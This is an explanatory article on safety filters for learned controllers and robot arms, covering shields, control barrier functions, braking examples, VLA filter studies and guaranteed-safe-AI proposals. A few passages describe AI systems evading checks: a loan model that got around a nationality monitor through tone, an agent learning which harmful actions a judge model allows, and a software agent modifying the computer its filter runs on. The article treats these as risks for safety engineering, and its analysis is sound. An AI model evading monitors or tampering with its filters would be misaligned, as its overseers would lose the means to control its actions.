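A program computes the shield by treating the problem as a game against the environment. It finds the states from which the agent can still avoid disaster even if the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, 6 litres could flow in before it can close the valve again, filling the tank to its limit, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The shield permits every action that is safe according to the model, so it restricts the agent as little as possible.

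A shield can offer the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. In four simulated domains, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. In a driving task, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

The guarantee holds only while the real system behaves as modelled. If the real tank filled at 3 litres a second, the proof would not cover what happened next. Building the model is also most of the work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a toolkit that generates the model automatically, but for small grid worlds, where software already contains all the rules.

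### Braking in time

Engineers often use control barrier functions to filter continuous movement. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain the method. The designer chooses a function *h* of the system's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe region, *h* may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the policy's action breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the closest action that meets it.

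Suppose a robot is heading for a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs *v*²/2*a* = 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 metres to stop. At 0.4 metres it has not hit anything yet, but no policy can save it. A suitable *h* is therefore the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*

where *d* is the distance to the wall. If the robot brakes at *u*, then *h* changes at a rate of *v*(*u*/*a* − 1). With α(*h*) = 2*h*, a robot travelling at 2 m/s has to brake at 4 − 4*h* or harder.

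| Distance to wall | *h* | Least braking allowed at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | none, but no speeding up |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 2 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 4 m/s² |

Another choice of α could let the robot wait longer before braking. But if it is 0.5 metres away and still moving at 2 m/s, any filter that works must brake fully, however good the policy is. Some filters simulate an emergency stop instead of using a formula. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) points out that such a filter must look ahead for longer than the stop takes, which here is half a second.

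If the floor is damp and the robot can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 0.67 metres to stop, so a filter that brakes only at 0.5 metres lets it hit the wall at 1 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a floor on which the robot can stop within 0.5 metres.

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) tests how a car's safety filter performs when its friction estimate is right and when it is wrong. With the correct friction coefficient, the filter prevented every violation on 11 unfamiliar tracks, where the unfiltered car failed every trial. When the true coefficient was 0.72, a filter that assumed 0.92 allowed violations in 73% of trials, and one that assumed 0.52 allowed them in 17%. Underestimating friction was therefore much safer than overestimating it, but still did not guarantee safety.

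The pessimistic estimate is not always obvious. When one car follows another, the safe gap is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) notes that the dangerous mistake is to underestimate the leader's grip, because the leader can stop sooner than the follower expects.

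### Filters for learned robot policies

A robot in a kitchen has to find obstacles before it can avoid them. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS as the first system to add a control barrier function to a vision-language-action model (VLA). A vision-language model names the object that the robot is most likely to hit, and depth cameras locate it. Software then encloses the object and the gripper in ellipsoids, and the barrier function, *h*, measures the gap between them. The paper also introduces SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to the LIBERO household tasks.

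AEGIS locates one obstacle at the start and protects only the gripper. Three filters from 2026 go further:

- Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, track every object as it moves. They use the VLA's own attention, which indicates the object it is reaching for, to decide which objects count as obstacles.
- Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tracks one hazard and also protects the wrist and forearm.
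- Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding.

All three tested the VLA π0.5 on versions of SafeLIBERO. The table shows percentages of trials without and with each filter. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over their four groups of tasks.

| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76 → 27 | 69 → 69 |
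| Agarwal | Mostly moving | 66 → 27 | 63 → 61 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Still | 77 → 9 | 49 → 56 |

The studies counted collisions differently, so the table can't be used to rank the filters. In each study, collisions fell sharply with little or no loss of average success. Success can rise, because a collision may cause the task to fail.

In the group of tasks where the target object varied, however, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter lowered success from 49.5% to 39.0%, though it raised the share of trials completed without a collision from 20.8% to 38.2%. Some failures occurred when the filter pushed the robot off its path and the policy then tried to pick up an object that the filter prevented the robot from touching. Others occurred when the task required a long detour that the policy did not plan.

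The filters also fell well short of the guarantees that inspired them. Hu, Liu and colleagues' proof assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids completely enclose it and the gripper. In six of Agarwal's 624 trials in one condition, the vision-language model identified the wrong object, so the filter guarded that one instead. Even when the filter had exact positions and movements from the simulator, the hazard moved by more than a millimetre in 18% of trials in that condition, compared with 22% when the filter relied on cameras.

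Agarwal lists other departures from the theory. The filter acts at intervals, not continuously, and only approximates how the arm's links will move. If no action satisfies all its constraints, it carries out the policy's original action. Park and colleagues' filter is more cautious and makes an emergency stop in that situation.

With Agarwal's filter, a real robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 trials, down from 11, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11. The filter is useful protection, but a factory could not treat it as a guarantee.

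Because these filters work on commands, they could also guard a robot that a language model controls directly. Leet and colleagues' checks on real arms were a simple version of this, with fixed limits on movement. People can also state more varied limits in words, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a single filter to enforce several of them. The filter reduced collisions, but they remained frequent on two tasks when it had to work from images without knowing the obstacles' exact positions.

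### What a better policy gains

A good safety filter should reduce performance less as the learner becomes more capable. A perfect filter blocks every action that could make an accident unavoidable and allows all others. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained behind such a filter can match the long-run performance of the best policy that never breaks the safety rule.

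The theorem compares against the best *safe* policy, so a filter can still reduce performance. For example, if the fastest route passes through a forbidden area, the filtered robot will be slower. But the result suggests that some of the lost success in the VLA tests was avoidable, since π0.5 had not trained with those filters. Park and colleagues also suggest that a better VLA could improve their filter, because its attention would identify the target more reliably.

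Perfect filters are hard to build. Oh and colleagues say that the standard exact calculation becomes impractical beyond six continuous variables, and their simulated car supplied more than 40 measurements, so they trained neural networks to approximate the filter. One version, which relied on a network's estimate of whether the car was safe, let some violations through.

Another version simulated the proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the car ended up safely at rest. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Stopping is a safe fallback for that car but would not be for an aircraft in flight.

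A more capable policy may also be better at finding behavior the filter doesn't cover. A robot trained with a filter on its gripper will learn to keep its elbow away from a glass only if the reward encourages it. Farquhar and colleagues saw a similar problem when their loan model got around a monitor for nationality by conveying nationality through tone. The filter still does what its designers specified, but it covers a smaller share of the harm the system can do.

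### Harm without a distance

Defining *h* is fairly easy for a moving arm, because a collision has a location, but much harder for an agent that writes code. The same command to delete a folder may be routine cleanup or may destroy a company's only records. An agent can also write a program today that does damage next month, so a filter would have to predict what the program will do.

Persuasion is harder still to limit with a filter, because no sensor measures how close a speaker is to influencing someone unacceptably. The same sentence can be sound advice to one person and manipulation of another, depending on what the listener believes and what the speaker is trying to achieve.

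Designers can still impose narrow limits, such as denying an agent internet access or requiring a person to approve payments. These limits are easy to define because they restrict the means an agent can use, but they also block harmless uses of those means. And a program confined to its permitted folder can still contain a dangerous mistake.

The alternative is to train a model to judge harm, but the limit is then only as reliable as that model. Even physical outcomes are difficult to judge automatically. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 detectors, based on vision-language models, that assessed robots' attempts at tasks. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. A capable agent might also learn which harmful actions the model tends to allow.

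### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of guarantee to AI systems in general. The approach has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system can affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

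The braking filter is a very small example. Its world model is that the robot can brake at 4 m/s², its specification is that the robot must not touch the wall, and its verifier is a calculation of the stopping distance. For a general-purpose AI system, the world model would have to cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

Sutton's argument that the world is too complex for people to write down is an obvious objection. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model need not be complete. It needs only enough detail for the specification and the setting, and it can allow for more possibilities than will occur. The water-tank shield's model, for example, includes only a range for each flow. But in an open setting, such caution can rule out nearly every action. If a household robot's model allows for a child behind every door, for example, the verifier may block the robot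 from opening any of them.

Learning the world model from data would avoid writing it by hand, but high average accuracy is not enough to make an agent safe. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day using a model that is right about 99.9% of situations will meet about one error a day. It may meet more if it searches for high-scoring plans, since some plans score well only because the model is wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that a model's predictive accuracy cannot establish its safety. Errors can also arise when an agent observes, remembers, evaluates plans or acts, and later updates can preserve them.

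Even if a model of a conversation perfectly predicted what a listener would do, people would still have to specify when influence becomes manipulation. More capable AI may help write models and proofs, but people would have to check that the specification matches what they intend.

Progress since 2024 has mostly been on separate parts of the programme. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods that learn a model and measure the error in its simplified description of the environment, and others that guarantee safe improvements to a policy. It presents combining these methods into agents that keep learning and verifying as a goal for future research. The guarantees are therefore still most convincing for narrow systems whose surroundings engineers can measure.

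### Who can switch it off

Developers can remove a filter even if the learner cannot, and competition gives them a reason to do so when the filter reduces performance. They can also weaken it by raising the assumed friction or shortening the list of protected objects. An agent that writes software may also be able to change a filter outside the learner if it can modify the computer on which the filter runs.

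Removing a filter late can be particularly dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that a learner may keep choosing unsafe actions because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. The learner can earn a high reward without learning to avoid the danger, so they insist that the shield stay on after training. A developer who sees years of accident-free operation may conclude that the policy no longer needs its filter, when the filter may be what prevented the accidents.
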